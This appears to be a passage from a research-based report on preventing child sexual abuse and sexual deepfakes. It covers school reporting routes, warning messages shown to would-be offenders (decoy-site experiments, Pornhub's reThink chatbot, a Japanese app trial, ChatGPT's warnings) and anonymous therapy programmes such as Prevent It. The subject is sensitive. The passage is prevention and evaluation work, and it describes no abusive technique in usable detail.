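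Schools have sometimes given pupils good reason to distrust them. Common Sense Media reports that boys at a New Jersey high school made fakes of more than 30 girls in 2023, and the school briefly suspended one boy. A Louisiana middle school expelled one of the victims there for starting a fight with the boy she accused.

### Colleagues and forum moderators

Fraud at work usually leaves records that witnesses can check. A clerk might notice that a colleague's invoices look AI-generated and come from suppliers nobody has met. She may spot the problem easily, but the person she would normally tell could be the colleague's friend or part of the scheme. A company therefore needs someone outside the team to take such reports, and staff need to know that they won't lose their jobs if they report something in good faith and turn out to be wrong.

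The moderators of forums where people share AI tools have more power than most witnesses because they read the posts and can remove them. But some will not feel responsible for stepping in, either because they regard a tool as harmless code or because they joined the forum for what it makes. Even if a moderator does act, people may just share the tools elsewhere, as happened after Reddit closed its deepfake forum. Training makes most sense for moderators of general forums, where abusive tools are a small part of the traffic and the moderators have no stake in them. There is no trial evidence for either group.

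### A reporting route for one school

At the invented school that gives its 14-year-olds six lessons and has named a contact person, a pupil sees a sexual picture of a classmate in a group chat. He doesn't forward it or take a screenshot, because either would make another copy. He notes who posted it, in which chat and when. Then he tells the contact person or fills in a short online form that doesn't accept pictures or require his name.

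The contact person replies the same day. She speaks privately to the girl in the picture before questioning anyone else, then calls the police or child-protection service as the law requires. Staff don't open or copy the image. She asks the police before telling the chat's members to delete it, because deleting it could destroy evidence. She never reveals how the school found out, and within two days she tells the witness that the school has acted.

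The school should promise not to punish pupils for having received an image if they report it. That promise covers only the school's own discipline, so the head teacher needs to agree with the local police, before the first case, on how they will treat pupils who come forward.

| Step | What the school does | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Makes clear that its rules cover private chats and disappearing posts | Staff hear first from the victim or her parents, though dozens of pupils had seen the picture |
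| See it as a problem | Treats real and fake images alike | Pupils wait while they try to work out whether it is genuine |
| Take responsibility | Tells pupils to assume that nobody else has reported it | Several members of one chat say they thought somebody had |
| Know what to do | Puts the form and the contact person's name where pupils will see them | Pupils turn up with screenshots, or tell a teacher who does nothing |
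| Act | Keeps its promise not to punish, and replies the same day | Reports stop after a case in which a witness got into trouble |

Because one report is enough, a small change in bystanders' behaviour can make a large difference. If each of 30 people in a chat has a 2% chance of telling an adult, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If each has a 4% chance, it is about 71%. The true figures will be lower, since the members are mostly the sender's friends and tend to stay silent together. It therefore helps to train pupils from many friend groups, as Green Dot tried to do.

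Pupils' ratings of their own learning are a poor test of the training. In *Online sexual violence prevention on a female college campus in India*, a bystander module raised students' ratings of their own knowledge, but it did not improve their knowledge test scores or their intention to step in any more than the comparison course did. The school should instead record who first reported each image and how long it had been circulating. If the reporting route works, more of the first reports will come from witnesses, and they will come sooner. Since the effect of training fades within months, the school should compare these records each term and repeat the training when witnesses report less.

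## Warning people at the moment they try

A witness can report a fake nude only after seeing it, and many abusive requests have no human witness. But the company whose system receives the request can respond immediately, both by refusing and by showing a warning that interrupts the person, gives them a reason to stop and often links to help. This is secondary prevention because the person has already made an attempt. The British advertisements against booters used the same principle.

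A warning delays an honest user by a few seconds, so by Gordon's logic a company can show one on much weaker evidence than it would need to close an account. It is harder to establish whether the warning changes what a would-be offender does, because that depends on what he would have done without it.

### Decoy websites in Australia

The best evidence comes from a bodybuilding website that researchers set up as a decoy. Social media advertisements brought young Australian men to the site, which had real articles on muscle and diet alongside fake advertisements for pornography. When a man clicked on one of the fake advertisements, the software randomly either sent him straight to the entrance page of a supposed pornography site or showed him a full-screen warning first. If he then clicked "enter", he saw a maintenance notice, and the researchers counted the click. The men did not know they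 were in an experiment.

*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that advertised legal pornography featuring women just over 18 who might look younger. Among the 419 men who clicked, 27% of those who saw no warning turned back at the entrance, compared with 38% to 52% of those who saw one of four warnings. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports a test with the same kind of advertisement and 474 men, which included therapeutic messages of the kind charities use to steer people towards anonymous help. About a quarter of the men who saw no warning turned back, compared with 53% to 65% of those who saw one.

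The table combines the two papers. Some of the shares follow from the published odds ratios.

| What the men saw | Men | Went on to the site |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100 | 73% |
| Warning about harm to the viewer | 74 | 62% at most |
| Warning about harm to the women shown | 65 | 62% at most |
| Warning that police may trace users | 81 | 51% |
| Warning that viewing may be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
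| Therapeutic message with a picture | 137 | 47% |
| Therapeutic message, text only | 120 | 40% |
| Legal threat with a picture | 117 | 35% |

The table has one row for men without a warning because the two papers probably share a control group. Each has 100 unwarned men, and the odds ratios in the later paper imply that 73 of them continued, the same number as in the earlier paper. If the group is the same, the later paper does not independently confirm the earlier one, and unusually keen men in that group would inflate both results.

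Warnings about the law did better than warnings about harm. The gap between 62% and 73% could be due to chance in groups of this size, so a full-screen interruption may not have much effect by itself. Nobody tested a blank page that men had to click away, which would have settled whether the interruption alone has an effect.

In a third experiment, reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022), the fake site instead offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Without a warning, 60% of the men continued. That fell to 43% when a message said that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. Adding a nine-second animation, in which a man uploads a picture and police arrest him, lowered it to 38%, but this further drop could be due to chance. The 528 men were split unevenly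 between the three groups (102, 177 and 249), so the researchers either planned it that way or lost more men from some groups when they deleted bots and repeat visitors.

This last bait most resembles AI misuse, because nudify services also ask men to upload pictures of women. But the warning was about under-18s, so a man with a picture of his adult ex-girlfriend could have decided it didn't apply to him.

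### Why legal pornography stood in for CSAM

The researchers used legal material for legal and ethical reasons, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes. An advertisement for real CSAM would have invited men to commit a serious crime. The researchers chose this genre because earlier research suggested it could be a pathway to CSAM.

The stand-in could overstate or understate how well warnings would work on people seeking abuse images. Men who click on an advertisement while reading about muscles have little invested in it, so they may turn back more easily than a man who went looking for abuse images. But the warnings had to be vague because the material was legal. A warning that viewing "may be illegal in some countries" is a weak threat, and a true statement that the act is a crime might work better.

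Whether a statement of the law would tell real offenders anything new depends on what they want to see. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, Bailey, Allen and colleagues (2022) analysed 20 of their interviews with men whom British police had investigated for viewing abuse images. All the men knew that images of sexual acts with children were illegal, but many were unsure about less explicit images, and a quarter had kept viewing some images because they didn't understand that these were illegal too. The men had all volunteered for a course run by the charity that did the interviews, so they may be more reflective than most, and they had reason to plead ignorance. Still, the law on AI-made images is newer and less familiar than the law on photographs, so stating it plainly could inform more people.

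CrimeSolutions rates the warnings "Effective", but its review covered only one message from each of two experiments, and the one from the 2021 experiment was the message that had worked best. The rating also covers only a single click on a single visit. Nobody knows how many of the men who turned back found similar material elsewhere that evening, which is the displacement problem again.

### A warning and a chatbot on Pornhub

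The largest real-world test ran on the British version of Pornhub. From February 2021, anyone who searched for a term on the company's banned list saw a warning that linked to Stop It Now, an anonymous helpline run by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse. In March 2022 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) added a chatbot called reThink to the corner of the warning page. It gave scripted replies, and about 80% of its users clicked buttons instead of typing.

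*reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) followed the project until August 2023. The table shows how few people took each further step.

| Step | Number | Share of the step before | Share of all displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and chatbot appeared | About 2.8 million | | |
| User asked for information about help | 1,656 | 0.06% | 1 in 1,700 |
| User clicked through to the Stop It Now website | 490 | 30% | 1 in 5,700 |
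| Contact with the helpline | 68 | 14% | 1 in 41,000 |

The steepest drop-off is at the first step, responding to the warning. Nearly a third of those who asked for information clicked through. A better website would therefore add little, but doubling the share who respond to the warning could double the number who reach each later step.

The rates are rough. The displays are counted by browsing session, so one person could account for many of them, and the total ranges from 2.2 to 2.8 million in the partners' records. The 68 contacts came from only 46 people, and the charity counted them because they mentioned a chatbot or a warning. The count may leave out people who called because of the warning but didn't mention it, and may include people who saw a warning on another site. Some people probably called without clicking through to the website, so the 14% is not a true conversion rate.

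At the same rates, an AI company that issued 100,000 warnings a year could expect about 60 requests for information and two or three helpline contacts. Including a link to help may still be worthwhile, since it costs almost nothing and one person who stops for good could spare many children. But if warnings prevent much abuse, they must do so mostly by getting people to stop without asking for help.

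Scanlan and colleagues report that the warning had a clear deterrent effect. Searches that triggered it fell significantly as a share of all searches between July 2021 and June 2023. However, the data start five months after the warning appeared, so there is no baseline from before. Aylo, the company that owns Pornhub, also keeps updating its list of banned terms, which changes how many searches trigger the warning. The share could have fallen for reasons unrelated to the warning.

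The evidence for the chatbot is slightly better because the partners switched it off for four weeks in July 2023 and left the warning in place:

| Month | On the page | Searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.088% |

Searches were about 9% more common with the chatbot off than a year earlier with it on, which suggests the chatbot helped a little. They were still 13% below their July 2021 level, so something else was also reducing them. The partners had changed the wording of the warning in May and June 2023, which makes the comparison less reliable. After the chatbot returned in August, the share of these searches did not differ significantly from the original warning-only period, but the data after its return covered only a short time. Because the warning appeared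 in every country but the chatbot only in Britain, comparing Britain with its neighbours over the same months would have been a stronger test.

The charity's own account, *Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024), makes the bolder claim that one message was enough for people to stop in 82% of the sessions that triggered one. The data show only that 82% of those sessions contained a single warning. Some people would have stopped after one such search anyway, just as 27% of the unwarned men at the decoy site turned back. A man who opened a private window and searched again would count as two people who had stopped.

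In 37% of the sessions with a warning, the banned search was the first thing the person did on the site. These people searched 80% less than the others but opened a similar number of videos, so many of them apparently stayed and watched legal pornography. But in 5,637 sessions, people received repeated warnings with no visible effect.

### Flagged players in Japan

*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) tested warnings on more than 24,000 flagged users of Pigg Party, a Japanese app where people, mostly teenage girls and young women, meet and chat through avatars. It is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned real users of a working service and followed them for months.

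The company behind the app split all its players at random into two groups. Every day, a machine-learning model analyzed how people used the app, such as whom they contacted and how often, but not the content of their messages. It flagged the players most likely to break the rules on sexual grooming and those most likely to be targeted. The company sent a message to up to 200 flagged players a day in one group, and flagged players in the other group the same way but sent them nothing.

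The message told players that they were using the app much like people who had run into trouble. It then listed three rules: don't give out or ask for contact details, don't arrange to meet, and don't send pictures of yourself. Everyone got the same text because the model couldn't distinguish predators from victims.

For the first two weeks, rule-breaking among women who got the message was about 22% lower than in the comparison group. The gap narrowed to 14% by week 12 but remained significant. These women also became targets less often, and they used the chat functions a little less at night, when most problems occur. Men showed no significant change in any period.

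The warning against grooming worked on women, who are rarely the groomers, possibly because the rules also forbid some of what victims do. A girl who sends her photograph or her school's name to a man who has spent weeks winning her trust has broken the rules too. If the women in the trial were mainly possible victims, the message taught them to protect themselves, and the men approaching them carried on as before. The trial would then have failed as perpetration prevention, even though it probably protected some girls.

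The wording fits this reading. Someone who might come to harm has good reason to follow advice about her own safety. A groomer learns only that the company has noticed a pattern in his behaviour. The warning doesn't mention a crime or a penalty. Takano and colleagues suggest telling men plainly that luring a minor is a crime in Japan even if the minor agrees.

But this interpretation is only a guess. The researchers knew the sex of the avatars, not the players, though the two usually match, and they couldn't identify actual predators. The trial also had about half as many men as women. In the first two weeks, men broke the rules 11% less than the comparison group, which could be chance or a real effect too small for the trial to confirm.

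Repeated messages did less, although the pattern is inconsistent. Women who got the message twice broke the rules about a third less for four weeks, and then the effect disappeared. Three messages had no significant effect. People may tire of seeing the same text, or the players the model flags repeatedly may be the ones no message will influence.

Rule-breaking also dropped steeply in the comparison group, because the model flagged people when their behaviour was at its worst and most then calmed down on their own. Without that group, the company would have credited its messages with nearly all of the drop, among both men and women. An AI company that warns people right after a bad request will see the same sort of drop.

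### ChatGPT's warnings and other AI companies

OpenAI announced warnings for ChatGPT on 16 November 2026, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. ChatGPT already refused requests for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Now it also shows the person a message that explains the consequences and links to specialist help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, but keeps the support available. Further violations can lead to longer pauses, then to the closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

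The company took advice from two charities, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation and Protect Children, and from Ó Ciardha and Joel Scanlan, the lead author of the reThink evaluation. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) adds that Scanlan independently evaluated a trial of the messages. Neither outlet gives the trial's results, so for now the evidence for the ChatGPT warnings comes from the studies above.

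Those studies don't closely match ChatGPT's case. A man at the decoy site could click past the warning, so a warning that stopped him had prevented something, whereas ChatGPT refuses the request with or without a warning. Its warning can only affect what the person does afterwards, on ChatGPT or elsewhere, and OpenAI can't see what happens elsewhere. Because the pause keeps the person off ChatGPT for a day, a fall in repeat attempts during that day wouldn't show that the warning worked. Attempts in the following weeks would be more informative, as long as OpenAI could compare them with those of similar people who got only a refusal.

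OpenAI has one advantage over Pornhub because its users have accounts. It can count people instead of browsing sessions and distinguish a person's first attempt from their fifth, unless that person opens a second account.

The pause created by a warning might interrupt an impulse, as a barrier on a bridge does, or act as a small penalty that shows the person that someone is watching. It could also send them to a service with weaker safeguards. For an opportunist, the first two effects seem more likely. The pause will probably have little effect on a committed offender who runs a model on their own computer.

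A pause also harms an innocent user far more than a warning does, particularly someone who relies on ChatGPT for work. So a pause needs stronger evidence than a warning, even though OpenAI imposes them together.

Other AI companies have published less about warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition, an industry group, on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses child sexual abuse. This is relevant to warnings because a victim describing abuse may use many of the same words as an offender, and a victim who receives a threat of prosecution may never tell anyone again.

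The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, examined several companies that offer AI companions and found that three did not direct people to help when their systems detected talk of self-harm. Two companies did not check user inputs or outputs across all their models. Without those checks, a company can't tell when to show a warning.

Search engines have far more experience with such warnings, and Google and Bing first showed the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's messages in 2013. Smith complains that many websites still show only a "not found" page to people who search for abuse images. A chatbot's bare refusal has the same weakness, since it gives the person no reason to stop beyond the failure of that one request.

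### Legal threat or offer of help

Legal threats and offers of help worked about equally well in the decoy experiments. When the messages came with a picture, 35% of men continued after the legal threat and 47% after the therapeutic message, a gap at the edge of what chance could produce. With plain text, 40% continued after the therapeutic message, against 48% and 51% after the two legal warnings, but chance could easily explain this difference. Pictures did not make the messages more effective, so a company can start with plain text and put its effort into the wording.

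A warning can address both opportunists and conflicted users. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation developed its messages with men who had been arrested. The four messages are that viewing sexual images of children is a crime, that it harms children, that it has consequences for you and your family, and that you can get anonymous help to stop. The first and third give an opportunist a reason to close the page, and the last gives a conflicted user somewhere to go. The Australian results support the second message least. It may be weaker still for AI images, because someone who believes that a generated picture hurts nobody will dismiss it unless the text explains who is hurt.

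Warnings that frighten people can have side effects. Scanlan and colleagues describe callers who rang the helpline in a panic after one warning, afraid that they were on a watch list or would go to jail. Some were angry and wanted the staff to make the warning go away. Others wanted help to change, and sometimes rang more than once. A threat evidently gets people to call, but some of them call to find out whether they are in trouble with the police.

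For an AI company, the two parts of the message can also undermine each other. A person who has just read that the company may report him to the authorities has good reason to doubt that the link below is anonymous. If a separate organisation runs the service and the AI company doesn't see what he tells the service, the message should say so clearly.

A first warning on an image generator might read: "This looks like a request for a sexual image of a child. Making one with AI is a crime here, and people go to prison for it. If you are worried about what you look for online, you can talk to a trained person without giving your name." The words "looks like" allow for a mistake by the filter. The second sentence names the exact act and mentions AI, so nobody can assume the law covers only photographs. The warning does not suggest that the person is beyond help.

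The same words would be wrong for a 15-year-old who has asked for a nude of a classmate. He probably doesn't think of himself as someone with a sexual interest in children, so a helpline for adults who do will seem irrelevant to him. He needs to read that the girl is a real person who will suffer because of the image, that making it is a crime, and that he can stop now. A better link would be Shore, a separate website that Smith's charity runs for teenagers worried about their own or a friend's sexual behaviour. The law on sexual fakes of adults differs between countries, so the company has to check what legal consequences it can truthfully threaten.

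Some people who set off a warning mainly need a different kind of help. Fourteen of the 20 men Bailey and colleagues interviewed named boredom, stress or low mood as a trigger. Scanlan and colleagues suggest adding a general crisis line such as Samaritans, partly because more people recognise the name.

### Repeating the warning

Warnings lose their effect over time. Requests for information from the reThink chatbot fell faster than the number of times it appeared, with the sharpest drop after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues think the same people were seeing the same page repeatedly. They advise changing its look and wording regularly, and showing something new to people who have seen it before. One idea is to use the charity's latest campaign films, so the page changes with each campaign.

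New wording could help if people have stopped paying attention to the warning, but it won't help much if those who remain are the most determined. The Japanese trial couldn't separate these explanations either. Either way, a company with accounts should respond in much the same way. Its second warning should differ from the first, and by the third it should do something other than warn. OpenAI's increasingly long pauses follow this logic, although nobody has published evidence on when each step should come.

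Tired readers are no reason to take warnings down, because new people make their first attempt every day.

### Handing over to a person

The reThink chatbot was busiest at 10 pm, but the helpline closed at 9 pm from Monday to Thursday and at 5 pm on Fridays, and it didn't open at weekends. The live chat was open for 18 hours a week, mostly in the mornings. People were therefore most likely to see the offer of help when nobody was there to give it, and a man who was ready to talk then may no longer have been ready by morning.

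Scanlan and colleagues recommend passing people straight from the chatbot to a counsellor, either by moving them into the live chat or by letting them call from the same screen. Some people drop out at each extra step, and a direct transfer would remove the need to visit a website first. They also suggest that a newer helpline in Australia could cover the night hours in Britain.

The chatbot could not fill the gap. Scanlan and colleagues read 132 of its conversations and judged that it had handled only about half of the typed ones properly. One person wrote that he had made the search by accident and asked how to get off the page. Another asked why he liked young girls, the kind of question the project was meant to answer. The designers had kept the replies narrow to reduce the risk of an inappropriate answer.

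A modern language model, which AI companies already have, would follow such a conversation far better. But it would be talking to people who may be frightened, suicidal or abusing a child at the time, and a wrong answer could do serious harm. Scanlan and colleagues want a future chatbot to be empathetic without trying to act as a therapist. For an AI company, that probably means a short exchange that calms the person down, answers simple questions about anonymity and the law, and connects them to a counsellor. When no counsellor is on duty, the message should give the opening hours and link to self-help pages.

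## Anonymous help for people who fear they will offend

Some of the people who see a warning already want to stop. In a survey of 8,484 people who used CSAM on the darknet, half said they would like to stop and 62% had tried and failed. Only 13% had ever sought help, as Davy, Beaufoy and colleagues report in *Adopting a user-centred design approach for the development of on-device technology* (2026). Anonymous helplines, self-help websites and therapy courses are available to these users, and ideally reach people before a first offence.

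### What the services offer and who uses them

Stop It Now, the helpline behind the Pornhub warning, offers advice by phone and live chat, as well as self-help pages. Davy and colleagues report that more than 200,000 people used the helpline or the pages in 2022, though this total probably counts someone who read one page the same as someone who called for months.

Germany offers full treatment through the Prevention Project Dunkelfeld, which the Charité hospital in Berlin started in 2005. The name refers to the "dark field" of offences that never reach official records. *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (Beier, Nentzl et al., 2024) describes a programme of behavioural therapy and sexual medicine for people with a sexual interest in children. It accepts people who have never offended and people whose offences the police don't know about. According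 to *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach* (König, 2025), the national network has 13 treatment centres and turns away anyone under investigation or on probation. Group therapy in Munich lasts about 48 weekly sessions, according to *Risk assessment and treatment* (Heindl, Schobel et al., 2024).

Troubled Desire, an app from the same German network, offers a self-assessment and training exercises. It attracts about 2,500 users a month and is available in seven languages, but Hillert and colleagues found no published data on whether it works. ReDirection is a self-guided course from the Finnish charity Protect Children. The first version has six modules, and the second has five and lets users exchange messages with a specialist. A trial is comparing both with a six-week waiting list, according to BiotechHunter's *ReDirection / Self-Guided ICBT to Reduce the Risk of Child Sexual Abuse*, a copy of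 the trial's registry entry.

Davy and colleagues are developing a different kind of help, an app called Salus that blocks abuse images on the user's device. The user chooses to install it, so it limits his access to the images with his consent. They interviewed 31 people at risk of offending, who worried mainly that someone would find the app on their phone, that their data would leak, or that using it would have legal consequences. The interviewees wanted block notices to be quiet and subtle.

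The people who come forward are mostly young men, and many have never discussed their sexual interests with a professional. *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program* (Stephens, McPhail and colleagues, 2026) describes 108 people assessed by Talking for Change, a Canadian therapy programme. Only 2.8% reported an earlier diagnosis of a disorder of sexual interest, but the programme's clinicians diagnosed one in 52%. Many had already received treatment for other mental health problems without mentioning their sexual interests.

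Stigma is a large part of the reason. Agatha Chronos, who studied the subject at the University of Bergen, found that many people attracted to children want help but fear exposure and rejection, as Science Norway's *Study* reports. One Canadian client told Stephens and colleagues that "the whole world kinda hates you". Another felt somewhat paranoid about who would read the online form he was filling in.

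Governments have been slow to provide such services. Under a 2011 European Union directive, member states are to ensure, where appropriate, that people who fear they might offend can get help. A 2016 assessment found that only seven states had put measures in place.

### A course of treatment, step by step

A man who has viewed abuse images can sign up for Prevent It, a therapy programme from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, without giving his name or an email address. The platform doesn't store his IP address either, according to *Features and functionality of the Iterapi platform for internet-based psychological treatments*. A member of the team interviews him by live chat to check that he is an adult, understands the language, isn't severely ill and seriously intends to take part.

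The programme uses cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and change the thoughts and habits that lead to a behaviour. Each week the man watches a short film, reads a text and submits a worksheet, and a therapist replies with individual comments. *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy on use of child sexual abuse* (Lätth, Landgren and colleagues, 2022) describes the eight modules of the original version.

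In the first module he sets goals and works out what usually happens before and after he views images. He might find that he views them late at night, alone, after a bad day at work. The second module covers what he does too much or too little of in his life generally, and the third explains what keeps a sexual habit going. In the fourth he explores his mixed feelings about changing.

In the fifth module, he practises noticing an urge without acting on it, and he lists his risky situations with something else to do in each. For the late evenings, he might decide to leave his laptop in another room and phone a friend. In the sixth module, he chooses what matters most to him and sets goals based on it. In the seventh, he tests a change in his daily life and learns why children can't consent to sex. He finishes by writing a plan to maintain the change.

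According to Iterapi, the platform's website, the therapy aims to teach people to cope with their urges without acting on them and to improve their quality of life. The therapists don't try to change whom participants are attracted to.

The average times that participants reported add up to about seven hours for the whole course. Talking for Change offers 32 hours over 16 weeks, mostly in online groups. Its clients valued meeting others in the same position, but one complained that the group learned general skills, such as mindfulness, without practising them for the moment they would be needed. He wanted to rehearse what to do when he had started typing a search. Warnings also appear at that moment, so a course could have participants rehearse what to do when they see one.

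### The Prevent It trial

Between April 2019 and September 2021, Lätth and colleagues advertised the programme mainly in darknet forums. They recorded 5,504 visits to the trial website, interviewed 185 people and enrolled 160 who had viewed CSAM in the past week. They randomly assigned half to Prevent It and half to a placebo programme.

The placebo looked like therapy, with eight modules of films, homework and feedback from the same therapists, but participants only reflected on their behaviour and were not taught how to change it. On average, participants spent as long on it as on the real course. Lätth and colleagues acknowledge that it may still have helped. One exercise, for instance, was to write a letter to a child seen in the material.

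The main outcome was the time people said they had spent viewing CSAM in the past week. Prevent It reduced that time more than the placebo did, by 0.18 standard deviations. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen person from the therapy group would do better than one from the placebo group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the two worked equally well.

Both groups improved substantially. Among those who still answered the questions at the end of treatment or four weeks later, about half in each group reported no viewing at all in the past week, as Karolinska Institutet's *Reduced use of child sexual abuse material after online CBT* (2022) explains. Those who answered were a minority by the end:

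| | Prevent It | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 80 | 80 |
| Average viewing in the week before treatment | 6.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Completed no module | 23 | 4 |
| Completed all eight modules | 14 | 27 |
| Reported viewing time at the end of treatment | 37 | 50 |
| Reported viewing time four weeks later | 16 | 24 |

Only 40 of the 160 participants reported their viewing at the last follow-up. Lätth and colleagues found no significant difference overall between the groups in how many people stopped answering. But 23 people in the therapy group never finished a module, compared with four in the placebo group, which suggests that the therapy put people off at the start. Its first module took 1.4 hours on average, more than twice as long as the placebo's. The team suggests opening with gentler material.

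Dropout could reverse the result. If everyone who stopped answering kept viewing, about 18 of the 80 people in the therapy group would have stopped viewing by the end of treatment, compared with 25 of the 80 in the placebo group. That assumption is harsh, since some people may leave because they no longer need help, but the data can't rule it out.

Another reason for doubt is that the therapy group started out viewing 1.9 hours a week more than the comparison group. Lätth and colleagues estimate that the therapy group's weekly viewing fell by an extra quarter of an hour each week, or about two hours over the course. Unusually high levels tend to fall without any help, as they did among the flagged players in Japan, so part of this advantage may come from a chance difference between the groups at the start. An analysis that adjusted for each person's starting level would help to settle this.

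The team had planned a waiting-list group, which would have shown how much people cut down with no programme, but the organisation that did the random assignment left it out by mistake. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Prevent it* (2020), also dates from nine months after the first person enrolled, although trials are normally registered before they start.

The trial shows for the first time that researchers can reach active offenders, keep them anonymous and still assign them at random. It is much weaker evidence that the CBT exercises themselves reduce viewing.

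### A second version, compared with a waiting list

Karolinska's updated nine-week programme, Prevent It 2.0, was tested against a waiting list, which had been missing before. McMahan's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Anonymous treatment for the prevention of child sexual abuse*, reports a trial of the English version with 203 people who were concerned about their sexual urges towards children. Those who started straight away reported a drop in the severity of their urges that was about one standard deviation larger than in the waiting group. Time spent observing children for sexual purposes, a measure that includes CSAM use, fell by 1.9 hours a week more than in the waiting group, or 0.52 standard deviations. The material they viewed also became less severe.

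A second trial, with 206 people using German, Swedish and Portuguese versions, had similar results. The evidence comes mainly from the German version, because only 36 participants used the Swedish one and 12 the Portuguese. The organisers had hoped for 420 participants, according to UKE, the Hamburg university hospital that took part.

The effect on viewing compared with a waiting list was nearly three times as large as the first trial's effect compared with a placebo. The programmes and participants differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the benefit probably comes from things the placebo also provided, such as a sympathetic therapist and a weekly count of one's own viewing. People on a waiting list also know they aren't getting treatment and may put off trying to change until it starts, which would make the therapy look better.

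If contact and self-monitoring account for most of the benefit, a cheaper service could achieve nearly as much. The ReDirection trial should help to test this, because it compares self-guided modules with and without messages to a specialist.

### Drugs, clinics and the Dunkelfeld dispute

Medication can act faster than therapy. In a Swedish trial published in 2020, Landgren and colleagues recruited 52 men with paedophilic disorder, mostly through a national helpline, and injected them with either a placebo or degarelix, which lowers testosterone. Neither the men nor the staff knew who had received which, as McMahan and colleagues explain. After two weeks, the men's risk score on a 15-point scale had fallen by 3.0 points with degarelix and 1.2 with the placebo. Two men who received the drug went to hospital with suicidal thoughts, so the treatment suits clinics that can monitor patients closely.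 The scale measured risk factors, and the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug prevented offences.

The Dunkelfeld project has a longer record but weaker evidence. Its first evaluation compared 56 treated people with 22 on a waiting list, without random assignment, according to *A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy*. The treated group improved on several risk factors, such as attitudes that excuse abuse, but its self-reported offending did not fall significantly.

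The evaluators had not tested whether the treated group improved more than the waiting group. Stephens and colleagues explain that Andreas Mokros and Rainer Banse did so in 2019 and found no significant difference, though the average effect pointed to a small benefit. With only 22 people in the waiting group, the comparison could easily have missed a benefit of that size. The results therefore don't show whether the therapy works.

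A later study followed up 56 people one to eleven years after they completed the treatment. The share using CSAM was 82% before therapy, 63% at the end and 75% at follow-up, although the material had become less severe. About 26 of the 56 had abused a child in person before, and two did so again. That number is low, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how many would have reoffended without treatment. König argues that several of the project's claims contradict criminological evidence and its own earlier findings.

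The relapse in CSAM use matters to anyone funding such a service, because a programme that doesn't fund contact after the last session may lose much of what it gained, as GlobalConsent did in Vietnam within a year. Some Canadian clients worried about losing accountability when their group ended and asked about a follow-up programme.

### Anonymity and the duty to report

Canadian therapists, unlike German ones, have to report that a child is at risk, and many researchers expected this to keep clients away. Talking for Change, a Canadian program that is not anonymous, still received referrals for 162 people between August 2021 and September 2024, including 104 who referred themselves. Clinicians assessed 108 people and accepted 58 for treatment, which 45 completed.

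A report to the authorities was seldom necessary. When a client disclosed a past offence, usually the child was now an adult and no other child was in danger, the police had already investigated, or the client had given too little information. The duty to report covers a child who can be identified, so admitting to past use of CSAM typically didn't lead to a report. Clients may have less to fear than they think, and a service can explain these limits before they disclose anything that might have to be reported.

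These numbers don't include people who stayed away. Only four of the 40 clients in the detailed evaluation admitted to undetected in-person abuse of a child, and Stephens and colleagues warn that fear of being reported probably lowered that figure. A service that isn't anonymous may miss the people with the most to hide.

Named clients seem to finish more often. About 78% of those who entered Talking for Change completed it, while 18% of the Prevent It group completed all eight modules. The Canadian clients had already been through a long selection process, which may explain their persistence better than the use of names does. But anonymous clients can leave just by closing a window, and the therapist can't call to ask what went wrong.

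The more serious drawback of anonymity is that a therapist may learn that a man is abusing a child and be unable to tell anyone who the child is. Swedish law required the Prevent It team to report, but they could pass on only what participants chose to reveal. They asked all participants about children in danger and gave out a link for reporting abuse images anonymously. These measures help a child who is being abused now much less than a name would. Supporters of anonymity can reply that the man would not have talked to anyone under his own name, so the child would have been no safer. That is probably true of many participants, though nobody knows how many.

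Anonymity also prevents researchers from checking a participant's answers against his browsing history or police records, or finding him three years later. As a compromise, the degarelix trial had one research nurse check each man's identity document at every visit, while everyone else saw only a study number. A therapy service could similarly have an independent body hold the names and report only the number of later convictions in each group.

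Even that would require a much larger trial. McMahan and colleagues cite research in which 3.9% of men convicted only of CSAM offences were convicted of another sexual offence within five years. If treatment halved the rate from 4% to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Prevent It trial took two and a half years to enrol 160. For the foreseeable future, evaluators will have to rely on self-reports and improve them with longer follow-up and fewer missing answers.

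### Whether the money is well spent

Critics of these services argue that people who volunteer for help are those most likely to stop anyway. This doesn't bias the comparison in a randomised trial, because both groups volunteered, but such a trial can't show what the therapy would do for offenders who don't want it. The charity that runs Stop It Now pointed out another limit in comments collected by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. The Prevent It participants were offending on the darknet and had paedophilic disorder, so they differed from the people the charity usually sees.

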